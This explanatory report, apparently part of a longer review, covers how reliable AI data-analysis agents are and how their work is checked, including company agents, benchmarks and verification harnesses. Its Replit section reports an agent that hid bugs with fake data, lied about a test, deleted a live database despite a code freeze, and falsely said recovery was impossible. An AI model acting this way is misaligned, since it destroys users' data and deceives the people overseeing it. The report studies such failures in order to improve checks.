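The judge was another AI model, GPT-6 Astra. The original scientists read three papers each, and the judge's verdicts agreed with all 41 of their comments on whether a paper had achieved its goal. Its verdicts also agreed with 83% of the weaknesses that the scientists would raise as peer reviewers and that its criteria covered. Neither comparison directly tests the integrity verdicts, because the scientists were judging the papers as science and not checking them against the logs.

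In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers again. It passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6, so the exact figure of 114 depends on the judge. But both judges rated the papers by OpenAI's agents as the cleanest, so bias in GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's own model, is unlikely to explain that lead.

Human reviewers were just as hard to satisfy in a smaller study by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Agents did all the engineering for two papers on unpublished research questions, but the original authors rejected both. Both papers also ran onto a tenth page, past the conference's nine-page limit. The researchers found no significant attempts to deceive the graders.

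### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numbers from 18 of the papers against the agents' files to find out whether numbers that contradict the records are more often invented or real results with the wrong label. They set aside 45 that were not results. Of the remaining 211, 158 had proper support and 53 did not. Of those 53, 47 appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, and 6 had no source in the files.

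| Reported in the paper | What the number actually was |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the proposed method, 0.9992 | Accuracy of the method it was meant to improve on |
| Average error, 0.045 | A standard deviation from another experiment |
| Average over three runs | The result of a single run |
| Cost multiplier of 1.57 | A program's running time of 1.57 seconds |

About four in five unsupported numbers were of this kind, after adjusting for how the researchers chose the sample. These numbers are errors, usually silent ones, but most are not fabricated in the strict sense because a computation produced them. The six without a source may not be fabricated either, since an agent can compute a value and fail to save it.

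An automatic check that only looks for a number somewhere in the agent's files, like one in Kaynar and colleagues' monitor, would have accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels in the file. It certified 85 of the 211 results, and 78 of those were properly supported.

They then ran the program on 99 of the papers:

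| Agent | Papers that passed the integrity check | Numbers certified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 14% |
| Each of the other six | 0 of 15 | 8% to 17% |

Claude Opus 5.5 did well with the AI judge but poorly with the program, possibly because the judge checked only a few headline numbers per paper, which the agent mostly got right. In the samples that people had labeled, more than half of the results that the program could not certify were properly supported, often in sentences with so many numbers that the program couldn't match each one to its label. The program's low percentages therefore don't mean that the remaining numbers are false.

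## Reports from organisations and studies of how analysts check AI work

Thousands of company employees now ask data agents questions, and usually nobody works out the answers a second time. Several companies have described their agents in detail but have published very little about how often the answers are wrong.

### Agents at OpenAI and Uber

*Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes a data agent that OpenAI built for its own staff. The company's data platform has more than 3,500 internal users and 70,000 datasets. A later interview, ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent*, gives a figure of 90,000 tables. Many tables look alike, but only some count logged-out users, so an agent that picks the wrong one will report a plausible but wrong number of users.

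Emma Tang, who leads the team, told VentureBeat that the model often settles on a table too early and starts the analysis. She called this overconfidence "a really big problem". The team now instructs the agent to compare more tables first, and Tang says this improves the results.

The agent also draws on company documents, experts' descriptions of the tables, and the code that produces the tables. In one of OpenAI's examples, use of a ChatGPT feature seemed to drop in December. The agent found that a logging fault had left some use uncounted since November 13, 2025. With access to the table alone, it could have done the calculation correctly and still reported a drop that hadn't happened.

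OpenAI has built several checks into the agent:

- It lists its assumptions next to each answer and links to the query results.
- If a query returns no rows, it looks for the cause and tries again.
- It asks about unclear requests. If the user doesn't reply, it picks a default, such as the last 7 or 30 days for a question about growth.
- It offers to save users' corrections for later questions, either for one person or for everyone.

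Saving a definition for everyone could spread mistakes as well as prevent them. If a manager saves a wrong definition of a refund, the agent may use it in other people's analyses too.

During development, the team at OpenAI runs test questions and compares the agent's results with those of hand-written queries. Xu and colleagues give no scores from these tests. The team estimates that the agent saves two to four hours per query, but this doesn't measure whether the answers are right.

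Uber's QueryGPT only turns a question into a database query, with an explanation. Khune, Busch and Johnson (2024), in *QueryGPT*, report about 300 daily users in a limited release, 78% of whom said it reduced the time they spent writing queries. After users complained that it chose the wrong tables, Uber added a step in which they confirm or correct the choice.

Uber also tests QueryGPT against hand-checked queries. The team records whether QueryGPT chose the right tables, whether its query runs and returns any rows, and how closely that query resembles the correct one. Most of these measures can change by about 5% between runs of the same system, so the team doesn't base decisions on differences of that size. Khune and colleagues don't give an overall accuracy figure either.

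In September 2024, Uber's QueryGPT still sometimes invented tables and columns, which cause an error when the query runs. It also invented filter values, such as "Finished" where the data contained "Completed". A query with that mistake runs without an error but returns nothing, so Uber checks whether queries return any rows.

The check would miss a similar mistake in the sales example. If the status column contains "refunded" but the query excludes orders marked "refund", the query excludes nothing and returns plenty of rows, including the refunds.

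### ClickHouse's test on its own questions

The database company ClickHouse has published an accuracy figure for questions that its employees really asked, though not for its agent's original answers. On a typical weekday, the agent receives about 100 messages in 30 to 60 conversations. For Brown (2026), in *The Agentic Analytics Benchmark*, the company built an artificial copy of its data warehouse, with invented customers but the same structure of 18 tables and 865 columns. It then narrowed down the questions:

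| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Candidates from employees' messages | 501 |
| After removing non-questions and questions that depended on earlier messages | 475 |
| After removing those the copied tables could not answer | 243 |
| After removing those on which three models gave three different answers | 204 |
| After a legal review | 201 |

ClickHouse gave these questions to 28 models in the same harness. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, answering 154 of the 201 correctly (76.6%). DeepSeek V4 Pro was two points behind, but each score has a margin of error of about six points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Running all the questions cost $52 with Fable 5.1 and $1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scored 65.7%.

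The company lacked an answer key, so it had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solve each question independently. When at least two agreed, their result became the reference answer. All three agreed on 51.7% of the questions. A panel of three models then judged the candidates' answers by majority vote, with the help of a program that compared the results.

No person checked the reference answers, and Brown acknowledges that nobody knows how often the models agreed on a wrong one.

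The scores are probably higher than they would be in everyday use because of how ClickHouse selected the questions. It dropped questions that produced three different answers, which are likely to be hard or ambiguous. It also dropped follow-up questions such as "what about those customers?" Follow-ups must be common, since employees send an average of roughly two to three messages per conversation. The experiments with split and changing requests suggest that models handle them worse.

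In every model with a substantial number of failures, wrong plans accounted for 53% to 82% of them, while queries very rarely failed to run. For Fable 5.1, 28% of failures came from choosing the wrong data, such as a table with one row per month when the question needed one row per customer. In Ma and colleagues' benchmark, by contrast, faulty code was at least as common as faulty plans, perhaps because those agents had to write programs to extract facts from damaged text.

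ClickHouse offers data agents as part of its cloud service, so it benefits if customers trust them. It has less reason to favor a particular model, because the ranking compares other companies' models.

### Survey statistics

Mathematica, which advises government agencies and foundations, tested models on 35 tasks using records from the American Community Survey, a large US census survey. *Trusting your LLM* (Nigenda, Dotter and Burns, 2026) describes two kinds of task: estimating figures for the whole population and estimating causal effects.

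The population estimates require weights, because each person in the survey stands for a different number of people. Suppose that one respondent earns $30,000 and represents 150 people, while another earns $60,000 and represents 50:

average without weights = (30,000 + 60,000) / 2 = 45,000

average with weights = (150 × 30,000 + 50 × 60,000) / 200 = 37,500

An agent that forgets the weights gets a believable income that is 20% too high, and no error message.

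Mathematica found that models that could run code on the data got between 75% and 92% of the descriptive tasks right. Without data or code, error rates were often large enough to change a conclusion. With code, ChatGPT 5.1 solved all the causal tasks but not all the population estimates, so the causal tasks, though supposedly harder, were not harder for every model. There were only 35 tasks in total, so one more mistake would lower a score noticeably. Badly labeled variables made every model less accurate. Mathematica sells help with adopting AI, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that clients need structured testing.

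### A model reviews its own answer

Asking the model to check its own answer is the easiest form of review. In *I Asked ChatGPT to Analyze 3 Datasets*, an article on the data-science site KDnuggets, Rosidi (2026) tried this with GPT-5.6 models on three small files.

One file lists 40 orders with the dates each was placed, shipped and delivered. Asked for the average delivery time, the model counted from shipping to delivery and began its answer with 2.6 days. Rosidi wanted the time from order to delivery, which averages 6.09 days. He writes that the question has only one answer, but a shipping manager could reasonably want the time from shipping. The more serious problem is that readers can't tell from "Average delivery time: 2.6 days" which period the model measured.

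Both averages also leave out 18 orders that had not yet been shipped. If some of these are badly delayed, even 6.09 days is too low.

Rosidi then gave the model its own answers, said that the numbers were going into a presentation for executives, and asked it to verify everything. He reported that the model fixed a wrong row count but approved two wrong conclusions, one of which was backwards. In one case, the model invented a correction that turned a right answer into a wrong one.

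Three files are too few to show how often this happens, but a row count is easier to correct because the model can count the rows again, whereas recalculating the 2.6 days gives the same result. Tang is more positive about OpenAI's agent, which judges its own work at the end of every task. She told VentureBeat that it is "fairly good" at this but gave no figure.

### Microsoft's advice on spreadsheets

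Excel's COPILOT function let users type an instruction into a cell, and a language model wrote its answer there. While the function was available, Microsoft's help page *COPILOT Function* advised using ordinary formulas such as SUM "for any task requiring accuracy or reproducibility". In an earlier version of the page, Microsoft also warned that the function might give a different result each time Excel recalculated the cell.

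The current version of Microsoft's *COPILOT Function* no longer contains this advice, because Microsoft withdrew the function on September 14, 2026, after a preview that began in August 2025. Old results stay in workbooks until their cells recalculate, and then Excel shows an error. Microsoft said it withdrew the function to streamline Copilot in Excel, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft is ditching the COPILOT function in Excel before it even launches*, so the withdrawal is not evidence of a particular problem with numbers.

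Users can still make requests in a side pane, where Copilot can write formulas, so Excel does the arithmetic and the user can inspect the formula. Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?* advises users to verify anything Copilot creates before relying on it, and to avoid using it for decisions in sensitive areas such as finance. Following this advice strictly would rule out using Copilot for much of what people do with spreadsheets.

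### Invented data and a deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from the coding company Replit. News reports describe two separate things that went wrong.

Replit's agent invented data before it deleted the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's complaint that the agent kept covering up bugs with "fake data, fake reports" and lied about a software test. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* dates this to July 17, while The Register's account suggests July 18. Lemkin also said the agent had created a database of 4,000 fictional people, which The Register lists as a separate error.

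The next day, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, Lemkin discovered that the agent had deleted a live database with real records on 1,206 executives and almost 1,200 companies. The agent did this even though he had told it to make no more changes without permission.

The agent then told Lemkin, wrongly, that the data could not be restored. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents, which may explain its false statement. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" is weak evidence about the cause, because it is also generated text.

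An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) states that the agent fabricated data to cover up the deletion, although Lemkin had complained about the fake data before he discovered the deletion. The entry also describes the data loss as permanent. Anyone who counts incidents from such records would therefore misclassify this one.

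### Why reports don't add up to a failure rate

Even perfectly accurate incident records could not show how often agents fail. Let N be the number of analyses, e the share that are wrong, d the share of wrong analyses that someone notices, and r the share of those that someone reports. Then

number of reports = N · e · d · r

Suppose two companies each run 10,000 analyses and report half of the errors they notice. At the first, 1% of analyses are wrong and people notice 40% of the errors, which gives 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 reports. At the second, 10% are wrong but people notice only 4% of the errors, which also gives 20 reports. If the second company checks more carefully and notices 20% of its errors, it will have 100 reports and look five times worse, although its agent hasn't changed.

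Whether anyone notices an error also depends on its type. A doubled order is harder to spot than a deleted database and can stay in a report for years. *A Scientist Was Presenting His Vibe-Coded New Work* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how the science communicator Paul Sutter presented AI hallucinations to colleagues. One of them spotted the problem during the presentation; otherwise, the incident would not have been reported.

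Companies with complete logs know N but not e. ClickHouse recorded every question, query and answer, but not which answers were right. OpenAI's employees can flag only the wrong results they notice.

To estimate e, a company could have someone independently redo a random sample of past analyses. If 20 out of 200 were wrong, the error rate would be about 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 15%. The result would apply only to that company's questions and the version of the agent it used.

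### What analysts look at

The number of errors people notice depends partly on whether they read the agent's explanation, its code or the data. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched 22 professionals at a large software company check analyses by ChatGPT's Code Interpreter. Thirteen were at most somewhat comfortable with programming.

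The researchers prepared ten tasks, eight of which contained errors. Each participant had about 40 minutes and worked on one to four of them while thinking aloud. The screen showed the AI's explanation, with buttons to reveal the code and to open the original and intermediate tables. Participants could not ask the AI further questions. These are some of the errors:

| Question | The AI's mistake |
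|---|---|
| How many items bought in November went back to the seller? | Counted units instead of distinct products |
| Which five Nivea products have the best ratings? | Missed the products listed under "Nivea Men" |
| What percentage of the shows in each genre is in each language? | Calculated the percentages the wrong way round |

Participants usually began by asking what the AI had done. They read the explanation for an overview and the code to confirm details. Once they noticed a problem, they tended to check whether the data made sense. One participant spotted a possible mistake in a flight analysis from the explanation alone, then opened the tables to investigate.

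Reading the AI's explanation first is quick but can mislead. In a task about the most profitable Bollywood films, the AI mentioned that some budget figures were bad but did not exclude those films from its calculation. Someone who read only the explanation could easily assume it had excluded them. The Nivea mistake is hard to find even in the code, because a search for "Nivea" looks right to anyone who hasn't seen "Nivea Men" in the table.

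The paper also illustrates the first error with a fictional analyst. When the AI answers that customers returned five items, he reads the explanation, skims the code and accepts the answer. Two colleagues did the analysis themselves and got an answer of two items. Unlike him, they had seen the filtered rows along the way.

Gu and colleagues aimed to describe how analysts check AI work, not to measure how many errors they catch. The participants were probably more careful than usual, because they knew that the AI might be wrong, had just seen it make a mistake in a practice task, and had a clear description of what the analysis was supposed to find. On the other hand, they did not know the data as well as they would have known their own.

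They also had only one reply to check. Inala and colleagues point out that in a longer conversation, ChatGPT's 2024 interface gave users no easy way to track different versions of an analysis. Someone who checks only the last reply would also miss cascade errors like those in LongDS.

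## Tests of changes to the pipeline

Reviewers miss many errors in an agent's work, so developers also try to design the software around the model to prevent errors or stop when one occurs. The clearest way to test this software is to change it while keeping the model the same. Changes tested this way include restating the user's conditions, wiping the Python session and adding a monitor for tool faults.

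### One model in five harnesses

DataSpace was the official benchmark of KDD Cup 2026, a competition for data agents. In each of its 410 tasks, the agent gets a question and a folder of about 20 files, which may include tables, databases, long documents and videos. It must return a complete table, and a missing row or an extra column makes the whole answer wrong. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DataSpace*, ran one model, MiMo-V2.5, in five harnesses:

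| Harness | Correct tasks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Build | 190 | 46.34% |
| Claude Code | 183 | 44.63% |
| DataSpace-Agent | 161 | 39.27% |
| Codex | 143 | 34.88% |
| Smolagents | 127 | 30.98% |

The best and worst harnesses differ by 15.36 percentage points. The seven-task difference between Grok Build and Claude Code could easily be chance, but the 63-task difference between Grok Build and Smolagents could not. Accuracy ranged from 28.5% to 66.3% across six models in the DataSpace-Agent harness, so the choice of model mattered even more.

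The five harnesses differ in planning, tools and context handling, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of these. Li and colleagues examined 136 failures by Grok 4.5, the best of the six models. In 60 of them, the agent had the result it needed but added or left out columns when it wrote the final table. Only three failures came from choosing the wrong source. A harness that checks the columns against the request could therefore score higher without doing better analysis, which may explain some of the gap between harnesses.

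### Rejecting an operation before it runs

Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Fail Loudly*, built a harness called RADAR that checks an agent's operations against what the agent has actually seen of the data. It works as follows:

1. RADAR searches the files and records which parts it has inspected.
2. The agent submits each operation in a fixed format that names the input tables.
3. Before a query runs, ordinary code compares it with the records.
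4. If the two conflict, RADAR rejects the query and gives the reason, and the agent revises it.
5. After a query runs, RADAR records the columns and the number of rows. If a filter or join returns nothing, it also looks for the cause.

One of RADAR's rules rejects filters for values that a column doesn't contain, such as "United States" in a country column that contains only "USA" and "Canada". The rule applies only when RADAR has a complete list of the column's values, because a value missing from a preview may appear further down. It doesn't cover filters that exclude a value, but a similar rule could catch the sales query that excludes "refund" when the value in the column is "refunded".

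Another RADAR rule rejects a join that doesn't specify which rows belong together, unless the agent says it wants all the combinations. A baseline agent made this mistake when it had to place two top-five rankings side by side. The database paired each row of one ranking with each row of the other and returned a tidy table of 25 rows.

The main baseline was Google's DS-STAR, in which a language model repeatedly reviews the analysis. All systems used DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the same 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks:

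| | DS-STAR | RADAR without its checks | RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent errors | 405 | 377 | 289 |
| Score on KramaBench | 48.4% | 64.6% | 72.3% |
| Score on DA-Code | 46.4% | 50.6% | 52.9% |
| Score on DABstep | 32.9% | 42.2% | 52.4% |

The last two columns give the fairest test because they differ only in the checks and their associated feedback and repairs. Together, these prevented 88 of the 377 silent errors, about a quarter. The rest of RADAR's lead over DS-STAR comes from other parts of the harness, such as better file search.

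RADAR improved on DS-STAR much more for some types of error than for others. Among delivered answers, the share with a faulty transformation, such as a bad join, fell from 12.4% with DS-STAR to 3.7% with RADAR, while the share that used the wrong scope or selection of data fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. A missing join condition is visible in the query itself, but a filter for the wrong group of customers looks the same as a correct one.

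RADAR was also cheaper and faster to run than DS-STAR. The 104 KramaBench tasks cost $1.16 in total and took 89 seconds each, compared with $3.47 and 307 seconds for DS-STAR. These figures exclude the work of writing and maintaining the rules. RADAR scored lower on DABstep's easy questions, with 80.6% against DS-STAR's 86.1%, a difference of four questions.

### Planning for problems in the data

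An agent may fail to report a problem in the data because it can't detect the problem, or because its instructions don't mention problems. Chen and Arifuzzaman, in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, tried to distinguish between these explanations using data-preparation tasks, in which an agent turns raw files into a table ready for analysis. The files contain traps such as unconverted units, incomplete coverage and sources that disagree. A program checks the data and searches the agent's answer for keywords showing that it mentioned the trap.

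The harness adds three stages to an ordinary agent loop. Before the agent starts, the model reads the request and lists the goals, the likely input files and the topics that the answer should cover. When the agent submits its answer, the model reviews it while code checks the file format. If the answer fails, the harness either sends corrections back for another attempt or flags the task for a person.

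With the extra stages, the Claude Haiku 4.5 agent's average rate of mentioning the relevant traps rose from 74% to 90%, and its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.90. It used 1.36 times as many tokens as it did without them. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.82 without the extra stages and, at list prices, cost about four times as much as Haiku with them.

The gain of about 0.18 in the average score breaks down as follows:

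| Source | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Planning before the work | +0.103 |
| More tolerant reading of submitted answers | +0.087 |
| Review and retry | +0.011 |
| Tasks that got worse | −0.019 |

In 15% of the ordinary runs, Haiku wrapped an otherwise acceptable answer in an extra layer of formatting, and the original harness rejected it. Nearly half of the improvement came from accepting these answers. Reviewing the finished work contributed only 6%.

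Chen and Arifuzzaman conclude that silent failure is "substantially an elicitation problem", meaning that models can detect more problems than they report. The rise in warnings supports this for Haiku, though the researchers could not measure from the saved runs how much of the rise came from reading answers more tolerantly. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did not improve. A model can also warn about a problem without correcting it, and the share of Haiku's runs with both correct data and the required warnings rose only from 46% to 62%.

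### Describing the data first

A plan is of little use if the agent has misread the data. In *Walk Before You Run*, Yuan, Ranka and colleagues added a stage in which the model describes a workbook before answering questions about it. The description lists the tables, their columns, the columns that identify each row, the links between tables and any signs of poor data quality. Writing it is difficult when one sheet contains several tables or a table is laid out as a grid. For a workbook about vehicle depots, Claude Opus 4.6 listed one link between tables, while the correct description has five.

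The experiment compared three conditions. The model received only the files, the files and its own description, or the files and a correct description. The paper gives detailed results for two difficult workbooks:

| Workbook and model | Files only | Own description | Correct description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company finances, GPT-5.4 | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Vehicle depots, Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
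| Vehicle depots, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

Claude's own description helped it follow vehicles from full depots to others with space. With the correct description, Claude answered two more questions correctly, but it had already calculated those quantities and only chosen the wrong multiple-choice letters. Gemini did worse with the correct description than with its own. It sent vehicles to the wrong depot in one step and carried the mistake into the next question. Yuan and colleagues suggest that writing the description may have made Gemini inspect the workbook more closely.

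Across 12 benchmark tasks and a workbook from a real vitamin D study, accuracy generally rose with better descriptions. The researchers chose tasks with complicated workbooks, where a description should help most. They also did not hold token use constant across conditions, so some of the gain may come from the model doing more work rather than from the descriptions themselves. They do not report the resources needed to produce the descriptions, though one description can be reused for many questions.

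A description also lets people correct mistakes before the analysis begins. If the sales agent writes that the customer table has one row per customer, a manager who can't program may know that this is false, and code can test it quickly.

### Functions tested in advance

Agents on DABstep, the benchmark of questions about payment fees, often misapply rules from the manual. NVIDIA's *Build an Agent That Thinks Like a Data Scientist* (2026) describes an agent that does not have to work out those rules anew for every question:

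1. A strong model, Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, writes programs for a batch of practice questions with known answers.
2. When a function works for one question but fails on another, the model rewrites it until it works for both. It then collects the functions in a library.
3. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, answers new questions with short programs that call these functions. It sees what each function needs as input but not the code inside.
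4. A strong model later reviews the answers, compares the methods used on similar questions, and adds what it learns to the smaller model's instructions.

| | Haiku 4.5 with the library | Opus 4.5 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Hard questions | 89.95% | 66.93% |
| Easy questions | 87.5% | 90.2% |
| Time per question | 20 seconds | 10 minutes |

The two systems use different models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the harness. But the change of model should have lowered the score of the system with the library, which makes its 23-point lead on hard questions more impressive. However, step 4 draws lessons from the test questions, though not from their answers. DABstep's hard questions are also variations on only 23 core questions, which is ideal for reusing functions. The 20 seconds don't include the time spent writing the library or reviewing answers, and NVIDIA doesn't report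 the cost of either.

A fixed set of functions can also reduce accuracy. *InData* (K, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) limited models to 100 small tools that each do one simple thing, such as filtering rows or calculating an average. The open model gpt-oss-120b answered 69.6% of hard questions correctly with these tools and 94.0% when it could write Python. The comparison somewhat favors Python, because the researchers kept only questions on which several models' Python programs agreed. Even so, a hard question often took more than 15 tool calls, and the model could make a mistake in any of them. NVIDIA's functions each do more, and its agent can still write Python to use with them.

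### Four checks on the sales report

A retailer could add checks to its own pipeline without any of these systems. Suppose the twelve monthly files hold 6,900 orders, of which customers returned 400 for a refund. The remaining 6,500 are worth $440,000, with $240,000 from the North and $200,000 from the South. As before, duplicates in the customer table cause the join to count 500 Southern orders, worth $25,000, twice.

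**Row counts.** The table has 6,500 rows before the join and 7,000 after it. Each order belongs to one customer, so any change in the row count is an error. Code should also count the distinct order numbers, because a join that doubles 500 orders and loses 500 others still returns 6,500 rows. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that flags any table that grows more than fivefold. It caught a merge that had silently made a table 260 times too long, but it would miss the sales table's growth from 6,500 to 7,000 rows, which is only 8%.

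**Totals.** After the join, the two regions total 240,000 + 225,000 = 465,000 dollars, which is 25,000 too much. The number of orders should also match the source files (6,900 − 400 = 6,500). If the October file never arrived, all these totals would still agree, so finding the gap would require a figure from elsewhere, such as the accounting department's revenue for the year.

If one file stores amounts in cents, its median order will be about a hundred times higher than in other months. A few European-formatted amounts misread as 1.25 dollars instead of 1,250 won't change the median, so code should also flag unusually small orders.

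**Tracing.** Every figure in the report should link to the line of code that produced it, which an invented October figure would not have. The link must also record the region, period and filters the figure describes, because most of the unsupported numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found in agents' papers were real results for something other than what the papers claimed.

Code can reject some faulty joins before it touches any data. *Grain Theory* (2026) does this by working out what one row of each table stands for, which it calls the table's grain. Suppose one table gives sales by customer, date and channel (shop or website), and another by customer, date and product. A join on customer and date produces

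grain of the result = customer × date × channel × product

If a customer used two channels and bought three products on one day, the join makes 2 × 3 = 6 rows and counts each channel's sales three times. Summing both tables by customer and date before joining them fixes this.

This check relies on what the rows are supposed to represent, so it would miss customers who appear twice in a table meant to list each customer once. The row count would catch them if it covers the full data. *Pipeline Denotational Design* (2026) warns that tests on a sample can miss faulty joins, and a sample of 100 orders might not include any duplicated customers.

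### Errors that pass every check

Suppose the agent leaves the wholesale filter on when it answers the manager's third message. The data contains 5,800 orders worth $349,000 both before and after the join. The units are right, and the reported difference of 15.00 comes from a real line of code. All four checks pass, but the correct difference is 20.00.

The checks pass because the code calculates its expected total from the table that the agent has already filtered. To catch the mistake, the code would have to base the total on the request, which includes wholesale customers and therefore implies 440,000 dollars. A wrong definition of a refund is harder to catch, because the expected total would use the same definition. An average of twelve monthly averages can also pass the checks, because no order is missing or duplicated.

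Lee (2026), in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, measured how often wrong answers pass an agent's checks. His agent, QueryProof, checks each query before it runs and then checks the result, looking for problems such as missing filters or impossible values. These checks rejected none of 140 queries known to be correct. But 14 of 86 answers that passed them during development were wrong, as were 8 of 24 in a later validation round. Both sets of checks use the same business definitions, so both can miss an error in a definition.

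QueryProof also uses rules to decide when to ask the user for clarification. If the company defines two kinds of revenue, the agent asks which one the user means by "revenue", but doesn't ask if the user says "gross revenue". When Lee let the model choose between definitions instead, the agent avoided a few unnecessary clarifying questions but gave four times as many wrong answers when the user's question was truly ambiguous.

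In the final test, QueryProof returned 37 answers. All 24 answers to answerable questions were correct, but the other 13 were to questions where it should have asked for clarification or declined to answer. The test used artificial company data, and Lee discloses that some wording from the test questions had leaked into development before he removed it.

### When several runs agree on a wrong answer

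Another common safeguard is to run the analysis several times and take the majority answer. If each run is right with probability p, independently of the others, and the wrong runs agree with each other, the majority of three is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If an agent answers a question correctly with probability p, and its runs are independent, a majority vote over three runs is correct with probability 3p² − 2p³. This is about 0.90 at p = 0.8 but 0.35 at p = 0.4, so voting helps with questions the agent usually gets right and hurts with those it usually gets wrong.

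Repeated runs of the same model are not independent either. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), on competition mathematics, gives a formula for how many independent votes N runs are worth:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two runs. At ρ = 0.3, eight runs are equivalent to 8/3.1, or about 2.6, independent votes, and no number of runs is equivalent to more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

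Runs can also repeat the same error, as most did in the eye-disease study. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) found similar repetition when the small model Qwen3.5-9B planned workflows. On 24 of 25 tasks where a wrong plan had won the vote, the same plan won again in another run. The winner of KDD Cup 2026 held five rounds of voting on which tables to use. In five of 33 tasks, it left out a table that a reference solution used, and in two of those five the table got no votes, according to *A Design Space for Data Agents* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026).

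A second model helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer, which are often the ones a company would choose. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) proves that no method that picks one of the models' answers can exceed an accuracy of 1 − β, where β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong.

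In DataSpace, all six models failed the same 76 of the 410 tasks, so β is 18.5% and choosing among their answers can solve at most 81.5% of the tasks. The best single model solved 66.3%. Perfect selection would add about 15 points, but a majority vote may add nothing. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right, but their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

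Asking the same model to think longer does not reliably correct a wrong majority vote, because *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) found that extra reasoning usually confirmed the original vote. Disagreement between repeated runs is still a useful warning. When all the runs agree, a second source of information, such as the accounting department's total, is more useful than another vote.

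### Code, agents and people

Rankothge, Hodgkins and colleagues (2026) describe a pipeline for loading scientific data in *Agents Propose, Code Verifies, Humans Decide*. Language models see summaries of the files and propose how to organize them in a database. Code tests each proposal with 39 types of check and does all the loading. A person approves the design before the code writes anything to the database, and approves the load before it inserts any rows.

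One dataset covered 151 people in seven files, and each file numbered its people from 1. In one run, the model proposed identifying people by number alone. A loader that kept one row per number would have reduced the 151 people to 30 and linked most samples to the wrong person, without raising an error. The code detected the repeated numbers and rejected the proposal.

Across four datasets with five runs each, 9 of the 20 first proposals failed a check. The system repaired eight, and a reviewer fixed the ninth with a one-line request. Rankothge and colleagues report that the checks caught every failure, but they count only failed checks as failures, so this result excludes any errors the checks missed. A better test used nine planted errors, such as a duplicated row, and the pipeline set aside or recorded all of them. Each dataset cost less than 50 cents in model fees.

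The same division would suit the retailer:

| Work | Best done by | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Loading files, converting units, joining tables, adding up orders, inserting figures into the report | Fixed code | The steps are the same every month, and someone can test them once |
| Finding the right tables, interpreting messy columns, writing a query for a new question | An agent with checks | The work varies too much to program in advance, but code can test much of the result |
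| Defining a refund, deciding whether wholesale customers count, judging why the South spends more | A person | The answer depends on the purpose of the report or on facts outside the data |

If a manager asks for the same averages every month, someone can test the agent's query and turn it into fixed code. The company can also store its definition of a refund, so the agent asks only about requests that don't fit the definition. The agent still has to recognize those requests, and Zhou and colleagues list missing clarification among the open problems of data agents.

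People can't review every step of a pipeline, so they should review only the decisions that can't be settled in code. In the 20 runs on scientific data, the reviewer had to approve every design, but only two runs had an issue that the system had failed to resolve.
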